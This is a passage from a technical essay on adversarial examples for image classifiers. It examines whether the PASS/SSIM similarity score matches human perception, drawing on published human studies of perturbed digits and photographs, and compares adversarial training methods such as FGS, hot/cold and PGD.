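The gap between the methods nearly disappears on CIFAR-10. In the BANG paper, Rozsa and colleagues ran the same attacks on two ordinary networks trained on these small colour photographs, with these results:

| Network | Method | Success rate | PASS | L∞ (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First CIFAR-10 network | FGS | 96.52% | 0.955 ± 0.097 | 4.1 ± 6.4 |
| First CIFAR-10 network | HC1 | 98.97% | 0.967 ± 0.101 | 18.2 ± 29.8 |
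| Second CIFAR-10 network | FGS | 96.71% | 0.951 ± 0.106 | 4.4 ± 7.1 |
| Second CIFAR-10 network | HC1 | 98.91% | 0.956 ± 0.133 | 22.2 ± 39.8 |

HC1 still has an L∞ norm four or five times that of FGS, but its PASS is at most 0.012 higher. The standard deviations of the L∞ norms are larger than the averages, even though no successful step can be smaller than one level. Most images must therefore need very small changes, while a few need large ones that raise the average.

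CIFAR-10 images score higher than digits partly because they need much smaller steps. The CIFAR-10 networks classify only about 80% of the test images correctly, so many of the images they get right probably lie close to a decision boundary. Image content also matters. On one LeNet trained with BANG, the few digits for which FGS succeeded needed an average step of 4.2 levels, almost the same as on CIFAR-10, and scored 0.82. A step of about 4 levels therefore lowered the score by 0.18 for digits but by only 0.045 for colour images. Those digits were only 1.5% of the test set and may be unusual, but the difference is in the direction expected from the SSIM formula.

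A photograph can also score badly if it is smooth. FGS needed a step of 21 levels to make GoogLeNet misclassify the goldfish photograph, and the result scored 0.341, below the average for FGS digits with twice that step. According to the SSIM formula, noise of 21 levels lowers the score that far only if the pixels in a typical window vary by about 9 levels or less around their mean. With a variation of 9 levels, the formula predicts a score of about 0.93 for a step of 4. FGS used a step of 4 on the goldfish for ResNet-152, and the result scored 0.917.

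Images of pure noise show the opposite effect. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked twelve images with a method that repeatedly adjusts an image until its class scores are close enough to a chosen target. They tried to make GoogLeNet assign each image to every wrong class, and averaged the PASS scores. With their standard targets, the eight photographs averaged between 0.992 and 0.998. Two images of random noise each averaged 0.999, and two patterned images that no person would recognise as an object averaged 0.960 and 0.995.

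Adding noise to an already noisy image barely lowers its SSIM. A grey image with pixel values spread evenly from 0 to 255 has a variance of about 5,460, and a typical change of 3.3 levels per pixel leaves its SSIM at 0.999. In a window as smooth as the one estimated for the goldfish, the same change lowers SSIM to 0.95. Rozsa and colleagues did not report the size of the perturbations in this experiment, so some of the twelve images may simply have needed smaller changes.

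The 2017 paper also gives details of the PASS calculation that the original paper omits. Rozsa and colleagues convert colour images to greyscale first, and they stop the alignment after 100 rounds or at a tolerance of 0.01. If they used the same settings for digits, the alignment would barely have moved an FGS digit, because it starts out almost perfectly aligned.

### One threshold for every dataset

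The same research group has used different PASS cut-offs for different kinds of image. The FGS 9 shows that their threshold for MNIST was at most 0.727, while their filter for training on ImageNet was 0.99. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2016) set the threshold at 0.95 for photographs of faces, though it prints the inequality the wrong way round, as if a lower score were better. About 250,000 of the 300,000 hot/cold photographs passed the ImageNet filter, but none of the four versions of the 9 would.

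The average scores for the first LeNet give a rough idea of how much the threshold matters on MNIST. The table shows the estimated share of misclassified digits that would still count as adversarial, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

| Threshold (τ) | FGS digits that pass | HC1 digits that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 53% | Over 99% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 0.9 | Almost none | 10% |

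At a threshold of 0.7, the success rate of FGS on this network would fall from 90% to about 0.3%. Nearly everything FGS produces on MNIST would then fail the formal definition of an adversarial example, including most of the digits that made the method well known. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would admit about half of them. But on photographs, a threshold of 0.4 would also admit the FGV goldfish that Rozsa and colleagues rejected as too badly altered, which scored 0.663, and a textured photograph could pass with noise of more than 40 levels.

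Rozsa and colleagues treat this as an ordinary property of the data and recommend a fixed threshold within each domain. That is workable for comparing attacks on one dataset. But if PASS measured how noticeable a change is, the same threshold should apply to a digit, a face and a goldfish. The need for separate thresholds suggests that the same score corresponds to different amounts of visible change, depending on how dark and smooth the original image is.

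The problem also arises between images in the same dataset. A thin 1 leaves more of the image black than a heavy 8 does, so the same FGS step should lower the score of the 1 more. With a single threshold for MNIST, an attack could fail on the 1 and succeed on the 8 even if the network misread both at the same step and the speckle on the black areas looked identical.

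## Does the score agree with what people see?

Rozsa and colleagues call PASS a "psychometric" measure and describe it as more consistent with human perception than pixel norms, but their 2016 paper reports no experiment in which people looked at altered images. Nobody seems to have calibrated PASS against human judgement since. The evidence comes from people who read and compared adversarial digits, and from tests of SSIM on photographs. The SSIM results are relevant because FGS doesn't move the digit, so the alignment stage of PASS has little effect.

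### A borrowed threshold

The original case for PASS rested on other researchers' earlier conclusion that pixel norms match perception poorly, and on Wang and colleagues' tests of SSIM against people's ratings of compressed photographs. For MNIST, Rozsa and colleagues add only that the L2 and L∞ norms "do not map well to perceptual similarity as defined by PASS". That argument is circular, since a disagreement between the norms and PASS cannot show which is closer to what people see.

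Later publications repeated the description. In 2017 Rozsa and colleagues wrote that PASS quantifies similarity "with respect to human perception", and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) presents it as a measure of the similarity that people notice.

The closest thing to a calibration is the 0.95 threshold that the group used for photographs of faces. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, justify it as consistent with *Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm* (Flynn, Ward and colleagues, 2013), a web-based pilot experiment on the SSIM values at which people begin to see distortions. That experiment tested SSIM without the alignment stage that PASS adds.

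A threshold of 0.95 would not suit digits, because SSIM heavily penalises changes to a black background. An FGS step of 2 grey levels is very hard to see on black, yet it lowers the score of an all-black window to 0.85.

### Can people read FGS digits?

Harding, Rajivan and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*. They recruited 600 people online and showed half of them FGS digits. The other half saw digits made with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly changes the few pixels that most strongly push the network towards a chosen wrong answer. The network was a simple sigmoid network trained on MNIST.

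Each person did three tasks, with 70 trials of each and no time limit:

- **Classification:** name the digit in a single image.
- **Discrimination:** decide whether two images show the same digit or different digits.
- **Similarity:** rate how alike two images are, from 0 to 10.

The classification and discrimination tasks test whether people can still read a digit, and the similarity ratings test whether they can see the change. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first two tasks.

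| Task | JSMA group | FGS group |
|---|---|---|
| Name an unaltered digit | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Name an adversarial digit | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Match an adversarial digit to its original | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Tell an adversarial digit from a real digit of the class the network chose | 99.7% | 94.8% |

People misread 17.3% of the FGS digits, compared with 2.2% of the unaltered ones. On this evidence, about one in six FGS digits was a doubtful adversarial example.

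These perturbations were unusually strong, however. Harding and colleagues picked the FGS images that differed most from their originals, measured by the sum of all pixel changes on the 0–1 scale. The largest total was 313.6, equal to a step of 0.4 at all 784 pixels. The average was 296.1, or 0.38 per pixel, which is about 96 grey levels. Clipping would have reduced the change that people saw. The average minimal FGS step on a LeNet was only about 40 levels, so digits perturbed by the smallest successful step should be much easier to read. The experiment did not separately test the step of 64 levels that Goodfellow and colleagues used.

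The difference in the size of the changes also complicates the comparison between the attacks. The JSMA digits had an average total change of 54, less than a fifth of the FGS figure. FGS may have done more harm because it alters the whole image, or just because its total change was larger. Harding and colleagues mention both possibilities.

People did better when the original digit was beside the altered one. They matched 95% of the FGS digits to their originals, although guessing would have been right half the time. PASS also needs the original for comparison. Someone inspecting a cheque or a form usually has only the altered digit, so the classification result of 82.7% is a better guide to that situation.

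Harding and colleagues did not compute PASS for their images. The rough calculation that gave 0.41 for an average FGS digit, with 57% of the windows black, gives about 0.31 for a step of 102 levels. That is below any threshold Rozsa and colleagues have used, yet people read more than four out of five of these digits correctly. A low PASS is therefore weak evidence that a digit is illegible.

### Do they notice the change?

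The similarity ratings from the same experiment show that people can see changes that do not stop them from reading the digit. For JSMA digits, the rating fell by 0.021 points for each unit of total pixel change, which predicts a drop of 1.8 points on the 10-point scale from the least altered digit (a total of 14) to the most altered (100). The amount of change did not significantly predict errors in the classification or discrimination tasks.

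The researchers could not repeat this analysis for FGS, because nearly all their FGS digits had about the same amount of change. People did rate FGS digits as more similar to digits of the wrong class than they rated JSMA digits. This is what we would expect if, as Tanay and Griffin argue, the attack partly draws another numeral. But heavy noise might also have this effect, by hiding the differences between digits.

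Photographs give a better measure of when FGS noise becomes visible. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time. They submitted the image when they first noticed a difference, and could go back to the original to check.

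Each photograph had ten perturbations. Eight were artificial patterns, such as scattered dots or a rectangle, and the other two came from FGS and PGD. The researchers enrolled 68 people and kept the results of the 42 who passed all four attention checks, in which an image suddenly became very noisy.

If a measure matched perception, all versions of a photograph with just-noticeable changes would be equally far from the original by that measure. The researchers tested this for the whole family of p-norms. A p-norm raises the size of each pixel change to the power p, adds the results and takes the pth root. The L2 norm has p = 2, and the L∞ norm is the limit as p approaches infinity.

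A comparison on the cat photograph shows that no p-norm matches what people see. One perturbation changed the red value of 288 pixels scattered at random, and another did the same to 288 pixels around the cat's eyes. A p-norm ignores position, so it gives the same value for both when they change their pixels by the same amount. But the median participant noticed the change around the eyes at 37 grey levels and the scattered change only at 62.

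No p-norm exactly matches what people see, but some come closer than others. On the panda image, the median participant noticed FGS noise when its 1-norm, the total size of all the changes, reached 1,068,581. The image has 268,203 colour values, so each changed by about 4 grey levels. A pattern of 96 coloured dots became noticeable at 31 levels. The table converts both results into other norms, treating every FGS change as exactly 4 levels except in the first row.

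| Norm | FGS noise | 96 dots | FGS divided by dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 1,068,581 | 8,928 | 120 |
| 2-norm (L2) | 2,070 | 526 | 3.9 |
| 3-norm | 258 | 205 | 1.3 |
| L∞ | 4 | 31 | 0.13 |

The two changes were equally noticeable, so a perfect measure would give a ratio of 1. The 1-norm exaggerates noise that covers the whole image, and the L∞ norm exaggerates a few large changes. The 3-norm lies between them and comes closest to 1. Sen and colleagues also found that the 3-norm fitted people's judgments best of the measures they tested, across all three photographs and ten perturbations.

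SSIM did not match perception either. For the panda, the researchers compared FGS noise with a perturbation that moved every colour value towards mid-grey. At the point where people noticed the change, 1 − SSIM clearly differed between the two perturbations (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹). They computed SSIM with an equally weighted 7-pixel window, whereas PASS uses a weighted 11-pixel window, so the result does not carry over exactly to PASS.

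Their ranking also depends on how they put the measures on a common scale. They divided each distance by the distance between the photograph and a completely black image, then looked at how much the results varied. This favours any measure on which just-noticeable changes are tiny compared with the distance to black. The 3-norm still does better than other norms in the unscaled panda figures, but its lead over SSIM is less certain.

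FGS noise became noticeable on the panda photograph at about 4 levels, and the average step needed to fool a LeNet is ten times that. Even allowing for the difference between a colour photograph and a small digit, most minimal FGS digits must be visibly altered. The low PASS scores of FGS digits are correct in that limited sense. It remains untested whether a digit that scores 0.4 looks more altered than one that scores 0.6.

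### Does SSIM rank altered images better than the norms do?

A score with no exact visibility threshold can still be useful for comparing attacks if it puts images in the right order. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) tested this on 360 images, made by altering 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths each. The attacks included FGS, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

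Eighteen people saw each altered image beside its original in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They rated how visible the change was, from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The researchers compared the average ratings with 18 measures. The table gives the linear correlation, calculated after fitting a curve between each measure and the ratings, and the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the images.

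| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 norm (number of pixels changed) | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues concluded that pixel norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible adversarial changes are. Their results support this for the L∞ norm but not for the L2 norm, which ranked the images slightly better than SSIM did.

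SSIM's higher linear correlation is not a real advantage over the L2 norm either, because the gap depends on the scale and the fitted curve. PSNR is a logarithm of the mean squared error, so for images of the same size it contains the same information as the L2 norm, which is why both have a rank correlation of 0.958. Yet rewriting the L2 norm as PSNR raises the linear correlation from 0.914 to 0.962, well above SSIM's.

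The L∞ norm probably did badly because the images came from different attacks. For FGS alone, a larger step means more noise everywhere, so L∞ should put versions of one photograph in a sensible order. It fails when comparing an attack that spreads small changes over the whole image with one that concentrates large changes in a few places. FGS and the hot/cold method differ in this way on MNIST, where FGS scores better on L∞ and HC1 scores better on PASS. The photograph ratings suggest that L∞ is the less trustworthy of the two measures. But on the printed 9, the FGV and hot/cold digits also scored better on the L2 norm, so people could prefer those digits without PASS adding anything to what L2 already measures.

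All of the correlations are probably higher than they would be for subtle changes alone, because the FGS settings ran from 0.002 to 0.4 and almost any measure can tell such extremes apart. A PASS threshold has to separate images near the point where a change becomes visible, which is a harder task.

Viewing conditions affect the result too. In *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), ten volunteers had two seconds to look at each adversarial image and its original before rating the image from 1 to 5. Participants in the study by Sen and colleagues could switch back and forth between the images for as long as they liked. A change that people miss in two seconds may be obvious to someone who can compare the two versions repeatedly, so anyone setting a threshold for PASS would have to specify how people view the images.

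### Small changes that turn one digit into another

A small change to a digit can also fool people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small norm guarantees that a digit stays legible. They ran three online studies with 399 people in total. Only the first, with 201 people, used MNIST. Each person saw one of three versions of the digits and named 25 of them:

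- 75 unaltered test digits
- JSMA versions of the same digits, with an average of 4.90% of the pixels changed
- versions that a member of the team edited by hand to mislead both people and the network, with an average of 4.48% of the pixels changed

People named 95% of the unaltered digits and 97% of the JSMA digits correctly, but only 3% of the hand-edited ones. The most common answer was wrong for every hand-edited digit. The hand edits changed about 35 pixels, slightly fewer than JSMA did. People were also confident in their wrong answers, averaging 4.19 on a 5-point scale, where the highest average among the three groups of digits was 4.47.

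People can easily read the hand-edited digits, but as different digits from the originals. The edits have in effect changed the correct answer, so a network that still gives the original answer is wrong, even though a test based on the original label would count it as correct.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call an edited image an invariance-based adversarial example when the edit changes the human answer but not the network's. Their method automates the editing. It tries small rotations and shifts to find the closest match to a given digit among the training images of other classes, then uses that match as a guide for turning the digit into the other class.

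When limiting the number of changed pixels, the method subtracts the original from the aligned match, groups the differences into clusters, and adds some of the clusters to the original. For example, removing the left side of an 8's loops can turn it into a 3. The successful versions changed 26 pixels on average, about 3% of the image.

The researchers also altered digits within an L∞ limit of 0.3 or 0.4 (about 77 or 102 grey levels), and one of them edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

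| Limit on the change | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (few pixels changed) | 55% | – |
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Direction therefore matters for people as well as for networks. Harding and colleagues used FGS digits with steps of up to 0.4, and people still read 82.7% of them correctly. Careful editing within the same limit changed the identity of 88% of the digits. The two studies count success differently, but the gap is too large to be explained by that alone. FGS follows a network's gradient, which only partly matches the features people use to tell digits apart.

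These digits also show a weakness in guarantees based on norms. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep the correct label on 87% of the test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. They matched the labels people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time in the main results, though the paper's introduction gives 60%. On the 50 hand-edited digits, its agreement with people was 12%.

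Neither study computed PASS, but many of these digits would probably score well, for the same reason as the 4 that becomes a 9 when a small white bar is added. If the 26 changed pixels form a block about 3 pixels wide and 9 high, they affect 247 of the 784 window positions, and SSIM would be 0.68 even if all the affected positions scored 0. For two separate blocks of 3 by 4 pixels, it would be 0.54.

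Both figures are higher than the average PASS of 0.407 for minimal FGS digits. A digit that has turned into another one would then score as closer to the original than a speckled digit that people still read correctly. Rozsa and colleagues introduced PASS to identify images that remain plausible views of the same input, and an 8 that now looks like a 3 is not a plausible view of the original 8. The ranking could be defended if PASS were meant only to measure how visible a change is, because a few new pixels may be less noticeable than noise everywhere.

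### Could a better score solve the problem?

Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple score can match human labels perfectly unless it can recognise digits. They call a distance aligned with human labels if, for any given image, every image of the same digit is closer to it than any image of a different digit is. For example, every 3 would have to be closer to a particular 3 than any 8 is.

Anyone with such a distance could build a perfect classifier from just ten labelled examples, one for each digit. To classify a new 3, the program would measure its distance to all ten and choose the nearest, which by definition would be the example of a 3, whatever the handwriting. Constructing the distance is therefore at least as hard as recognising the digits. PASS is not such a distance, since two people's 3s can differ much more in structure than a 3 and an 8 made from it.

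PASS would still be useful if it met the weaker requirement that people give every image scoring above the threshold τ its original label. A high enough τ would achieve this, trivially at τ = 1. But the estimates for edited digits suggest that the threshold for MNIST would have to be well above 0.68, and almost no FGS digit scores that high. Lowering τ to accept FGS digits would also accept digits that have changed into other digits.

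A second test could remove this conflict. People, or a separate label check, would decide whether the digit is still legible, and PASS or another score would measure only how visible the change is. Sharif and colleagues recommend using experiments with people alongside similarity metrics until better metrics exist.

### Attacks aimed at the score

Using a threshold to decide which images count as adversarial gives an attacker a reason to raise the score. This is fairly easy with SSIM because it is differentiable, and its gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise or lower the score. The alignment stage in PASS makes the gradient harder to calculate, but this matters little when the attack does not move the image.

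Sharif and colleagues steered attacks this way in their other two studies, which tested the legibility of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Each study had 99 participants. In one, all altered images had an L2 distance of 6 from the original, but some attacks started from an image with high SSIM and others from one with low SSIM. In the other, the L∞ distance was 0.1, and the attack raised or lowered SSIM after every step.

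| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered, high SSIM | Altered, low SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of correct answers. The experiment is the best evidence for SSIM, because images at the same pixel-norm distance were much easier to recognise when their SSIM was high. It also shows that an attacker can adjust SSIM and still succeed. However, the photographs have no large black background, so the experiment does not test the part of SSIM that most influences the scores of digits.

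Two images can also have a high SSIM even though they show different things. Sharif and colleagues compared photographs of two different animals and found an SSIM of 0.89, while a noisy copy of the first photograph scored 0.77. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the SSIM was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for a noisy copy. Rozsa and colleagues use 0.95 as their PASS threshold for faces, so their test could accept a face swap and reject a noisy copy.

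SSIM can also give a low score to images that look alike. A slightly rotated and shifted photograph of a horse looked much like the original but had an SSIM of 0.36. The alignment stage in PASS should correct most of this error, but it doesn't help with the swapped faces, because they are already in the right place.

On MNIST, an attacker could raise PASS considerably by moving the changes from the black background to the strokes, without calculating any gradient of SSIM. The score would rise whether or not people found the changes less noticeable.

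Learned metrics are the main alternative to fixed formulas such as SSIM. They compare the activations that two images produce inside a neural network. LPIPS, a widely used example, weights these activations to fit human judgements of similarity, and DreamSim adjusts the networks themselves to fit them. Learned metrics can capture patterns that a formula based on brightness and contrast misses.

Adversarial images are a hard case for such metrics because the attacker designs the change to disturb a network's activations. Sen and colleagues tested a basic version that used the last hidden layer of Inception V3, a network for classifying photographs, without adjusting it to fit human judgements. For the macaw, the just-noticeable image with scattered red dots had a median distance of 1.8 from the original. The just-noticeable PGD image had a distance of 13.6, over seven times as far, though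 people found the two changes equally hard to see. Across all the perturbations, this measure fitted human judgements worse than SSIM or the best pixel norms.

The PGD attack targeted the same network that supplied the measure, which probably made the result worse. LPIPS and DreamSim are fitted to human judgements, which may reduce the error, but they are still neural networks with gradients. An attacker can use those gradients to look for a visible change that barely affects the score or an invisible change that lowers it sharply.

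## Which adversarial digits make the best training data?

Even an imperfect measure of how visible an alteration is could help researchers choose training data. In adversarial training, a network trains on altered images with their original labels so that it learns to classify them correctly. Researchers have used it to reduce errors on ordinary digits or on altered ones, and the best method for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

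### Training on FGS digits

Goodfellow and colleagues built FGS into the training loss of a maxout network:

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on a clean digit x. The second is the loss on the FGS version of the same digit, with ε set to 0.25. The two terms have equal weight, a first guess that worked well enough to keep. Each training step computes new FGS digits from the network's current parameters, so the attack adapts as the network changes.

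This training cut the error on ordinary test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes in 10,000. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and chose when to stop training by its error on FGS versions of a validation set. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, four of five runs reached 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that this average is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% that a Boltzmann machine with dropout had already achieved.

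The effect on altered digits was much larger. The error on FGS digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong.

A second test suggests that 17.9% understates how vulnerable the retrained network is. FGS digits made for the original network caused an error of 19.6% on the retrained one. An attack that uses a network's own gradient should cause at least as many errors as one that uses another network's gradient, but here it caused slightly fewer. The retrained network's gradient had probably become a poor guide to its remaining weaknesses, and an attack that didn't rely on a single gradient might have found many more mistakes.

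### Random noise and weight penalties

To check that the direction of the change mattered, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on random noise of the same maximum size. One network trained on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on digits with a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25 added to each pixel. Their error rates on FGS digits were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as for a network trained without noise.

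Random noise rarely makes a digit harder to classify because its effects on the network's score mostly cancel. It often even lowers the loss, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. FGS finds the rare noisy versions that the network misclassifies.

In logistic regression, training on FGS digits is equivalent to subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the correct class's lead before computing the loss. Once the lead is large enough, the loss is close to zero and this penalty fades, whereas an ordinary weight penalty remains however well the network does. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried an ordinary weight penalty on the first layer of a maxout network. A coefficient of 0.0025 left the error on the training digits above 5%, and smaller coefficients did not improve accuracy on new digits.

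### The 2016 comparison

Rozsa and colleagues argued that training data should include many kinds of altered digits, some changed more than is needed to fool the network. They called these images hard positives. A minimal adversarial digit lies just past the decision boundary, so a network can correct its mistake by moving the boundary slightly. A digit further along the same direction requires a larger correction.

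The experiment started with three LeNets, each given 10,000 steps of ordinary training. Each network had its own set of altered digits. Each fine-tuning run continued a network's training on the new data for another 20,000 steps. Three runs per network, with the images in different orders, produced nine fine-tuned networks for each kind of training data.

The tests used the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test digits and 70,000 altered digits held back from training. The altered set had 5,000 digits of each of 14 types: FGS, FGV, HC1 to HC9, HC1 pushed 5% and 10% beyond the minimal change, and a version of HC1 that used only the signs of the derivatives. The ± figures in the table show the spread across networks.

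| Training data | Error on ordinary digits | Error on altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits only (basic LeNet) | 0.937% ± 0.110 | 64.21% |
| FGS | 0.790% ± 0.122 | 31.06% |
| Hot/cold, five wrong classes, signs only | 0.733% ± 0.032 | 29.29% |
| Hot/cold, five wrong classes | 0.723% ± 0.047 | 21.52% |
| FGV | 0.697% ± 0.031 | 29.61% |
| One million InfiMNIST digits | 0.697% ± 0.021 | 48.35% |
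| Hot/cold, all nine wrong classes | 0.683% ± 0.057 | 21.10% |
| The same, pushed 5% further | 0.673% ± 0.035 | 14.85% |

Training on the hot/cold digits pushed 5% further gave the best results on both ordinary and altered digits. Compared with the basic LeNet, the network trained on them made about 26 fewer mistakes on the ordinary test digits, and its error on altered digits was more than three quarters lower.

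In the InfiMNIST row, training on random shifts and distortions reduced ordinary errors as much as FGV did, but left the network far more vulnerable to adversarial digits.

### Problems with the comparison

Part of the improvement over the basic LeNet may come from longer training. The fine-tuned networks trained for 30,000 steps in total, compared with 10,000 for the basic ones. The table has no row for networks trained for the extra 20,000 steps on ordinary digits.

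Comparisons between the fine-tuned networks avoid this problem, but the amount of training data varies. Rozsa and colleagues used 37,663 FGV digits and about 340,000 digits in each of the nine-class hot/cold sets, or about nine times as many, as expected with nine targets per original. The hot/cold networks had more images as well as more varied ones. Going from five wrong classes to nine barely changed the error on altered digits, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the hot/cold networks' advantage.

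The altered test set also favours hot/cold training, because 12 of its 14 types are hot/cold digits and only one is FGS. A network trained on hot/cold digits was therefore tested mostly on familiar attacks, unlike one trained on FGS digits. The comparison between raw derivatives and signs has the same problem. With five wrong classes in both cases, raw derivatives gave an error of 21.52% and signs gave 29.29%, but 12 of the 14 test types use raw values.

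Many of the differences on ordinary digits are too small to matter. The 5% push lowered the error from 0.683% to 0.673%, a difference of one digit in 10,000. The gap between FGS and the best hot/cold set is about 12 digits, but the FGS networks varied by about that much. Rozsa and colleagues say the advantage of hot/cold training over InfiMNIST is not statistically significant.

The most serious limitation is that the altered test digits were fixed before fine-tuning. They targeted the three original LeNets, which misclassified only 64.21% of them because many digits made for one network did not fool the others. If each network supplied a third of the set and misclassified all of its own digits, it misclassified about 46% of the rest. Fine-tuning moves the decision boundary, so a fine-tuned network may classify the old digits correctly and still be vulnerable to new attacks. A real attacker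 would compute a new gradient for the fine-tuned network.

Rozsa and colleagues' original table also lists errors of 0.782% and 17.9% for Goodfellow and colleagues' FGS training. Those figures come from a maxout network, and the 17.9% is for FGS digits aimed at the retrained network itself, so they don't show whether this FGS training would do better or worse than hot/cold training on a LeNet.

### How much should the training images change?

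Rozsa and colleagues also trained networks on altered digits from one range of PASS scores at a time. Digits with intermediate scores gave better results than those with the highest or lowest scores. Networks trained on the highest-scoring digits made more mistakes on ordinary digits and many more on altered ones. Training only on digits that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 worked well even though the altered test digits came from every range.

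A plausible explanation is that a digit with a very high PASS is nearly identical to one the network has already learned, so training on it moves the decision boundary very little. A digit with a very low PASS may be so distorted that learning to read it doesn't help with real handwriting.

The nine-class hot/cold sets give a cleaner test of pushing digits further. They used the same directions and about the same number of images, and the 5% push reduced the error on altered digits from 21.10% to 14.85%. Even in this comparison, two of the 14 test types, making up 14.3% of the test set, were pushed digits, so better results on those two types alone could account for the whole reduction.

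These results don't show that PASS is the right way to choose the images. Larger perturbations lower PASS, so sorting by the L2 norm might select nearly the same digits. The best PASS range may also depend on the method and on how much of the image is black, since both affect the score. To isolate the effect of PASS, an experiment would need the same number of images from a single method in every range, and a second set of ranges based on a pixel norm.

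Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, tested how far to alter training images, but did not use PASS. They made the images with PGD, which repeats small FGS steps, and stopped a set number of steps after the network first gave a wrong answer. Stopping at the first wrong answer gave the best accuracy on unaltered images. One more step lowered that accuracy slightly and made the network more robust. Beyond about two extra steps, robustness levelled off while accuracy on unaltered images kept falling.

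Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to images moved so far into another class that they mix with its genuine members. Their results support moving images slightly past the class boundary but no further. The results come from CIFAR-10 and, in part, from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, so the best distance for MNIST may differ.

### Training on iterative attacks

Adversarial training changed direction with Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They stated the goal as a min-max problem:

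minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label, and δ is any change within the L∞ limit. The inner part finds the change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that loss as small as possible. FGS estimates the inner maximum in one step, and PGD estimates it more accurately.

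For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, with a limit of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels. Their network had two convolutional layers, like LeNet, but more filters and a larger hidden layer. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% of FGS digits. After PGD training, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% on FGS digits. Against their strongest attack, 100 PGD steps with 20 random starts, its accuracy fell to 89.3%.

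They also found that FGS training fails when the limit is large. On MNIST at 0.3, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD. Their figures for the smaller of two CIFAR-10 networks show the same failure:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on FGS images | Accuracy on 20-step PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| FGS | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

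The FGS-trained network did better on altered images than on clean ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes the same effect and calls it label leaking. FGS uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable pattern, from which a network can learn to recognise the label. The paper therefore advises against testing FGS-trained networks with FGS. Goodfellow and colleagues tested their network only with FGS, at a step of 0.25, so its 17.9% error is weak evidence of robustness.

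FGS training can work if the attack starts from a random point within the limit. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained two small MNIST networks, one with 40-step PGD and one with a single FGS step from a random start. Both classified 99.20% of clean digits correctly. Against PGD with a limit of 0.3, the PGD-trained network scored 89.90% and the FGS-trained network 88.77%. An exact check of all possible changes up to 0.1 gave 96.7% and 96.8%, respectively, so a weak attack does not explain the apparent robustness.

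Wong and colleagues suggest that ordinary FGS training fails because every pixel changes by exactly 0 or ±ε, so the network never trains on changes in between. A random start adds these intermediate changes. Even then, with the wrong step size or training schedule, accuracy against PGD can suddenly fall to 0%, which they call catastrophic overfitting.

The success of PGD training also complicates the advice to use digits with intermediate PASS scores. Minimal FGS digits change by about 40 grey levels on average and score 0.41, so PGD digits, which change by up to 77 levels, probably score even lower. Networks trained on them still withstood new attacks. Scores of 0.8 to 0.9 may suit fine-tuning on a fixed set of digits, but good training data doesn't generally require them.

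### The limits of robust digit networks

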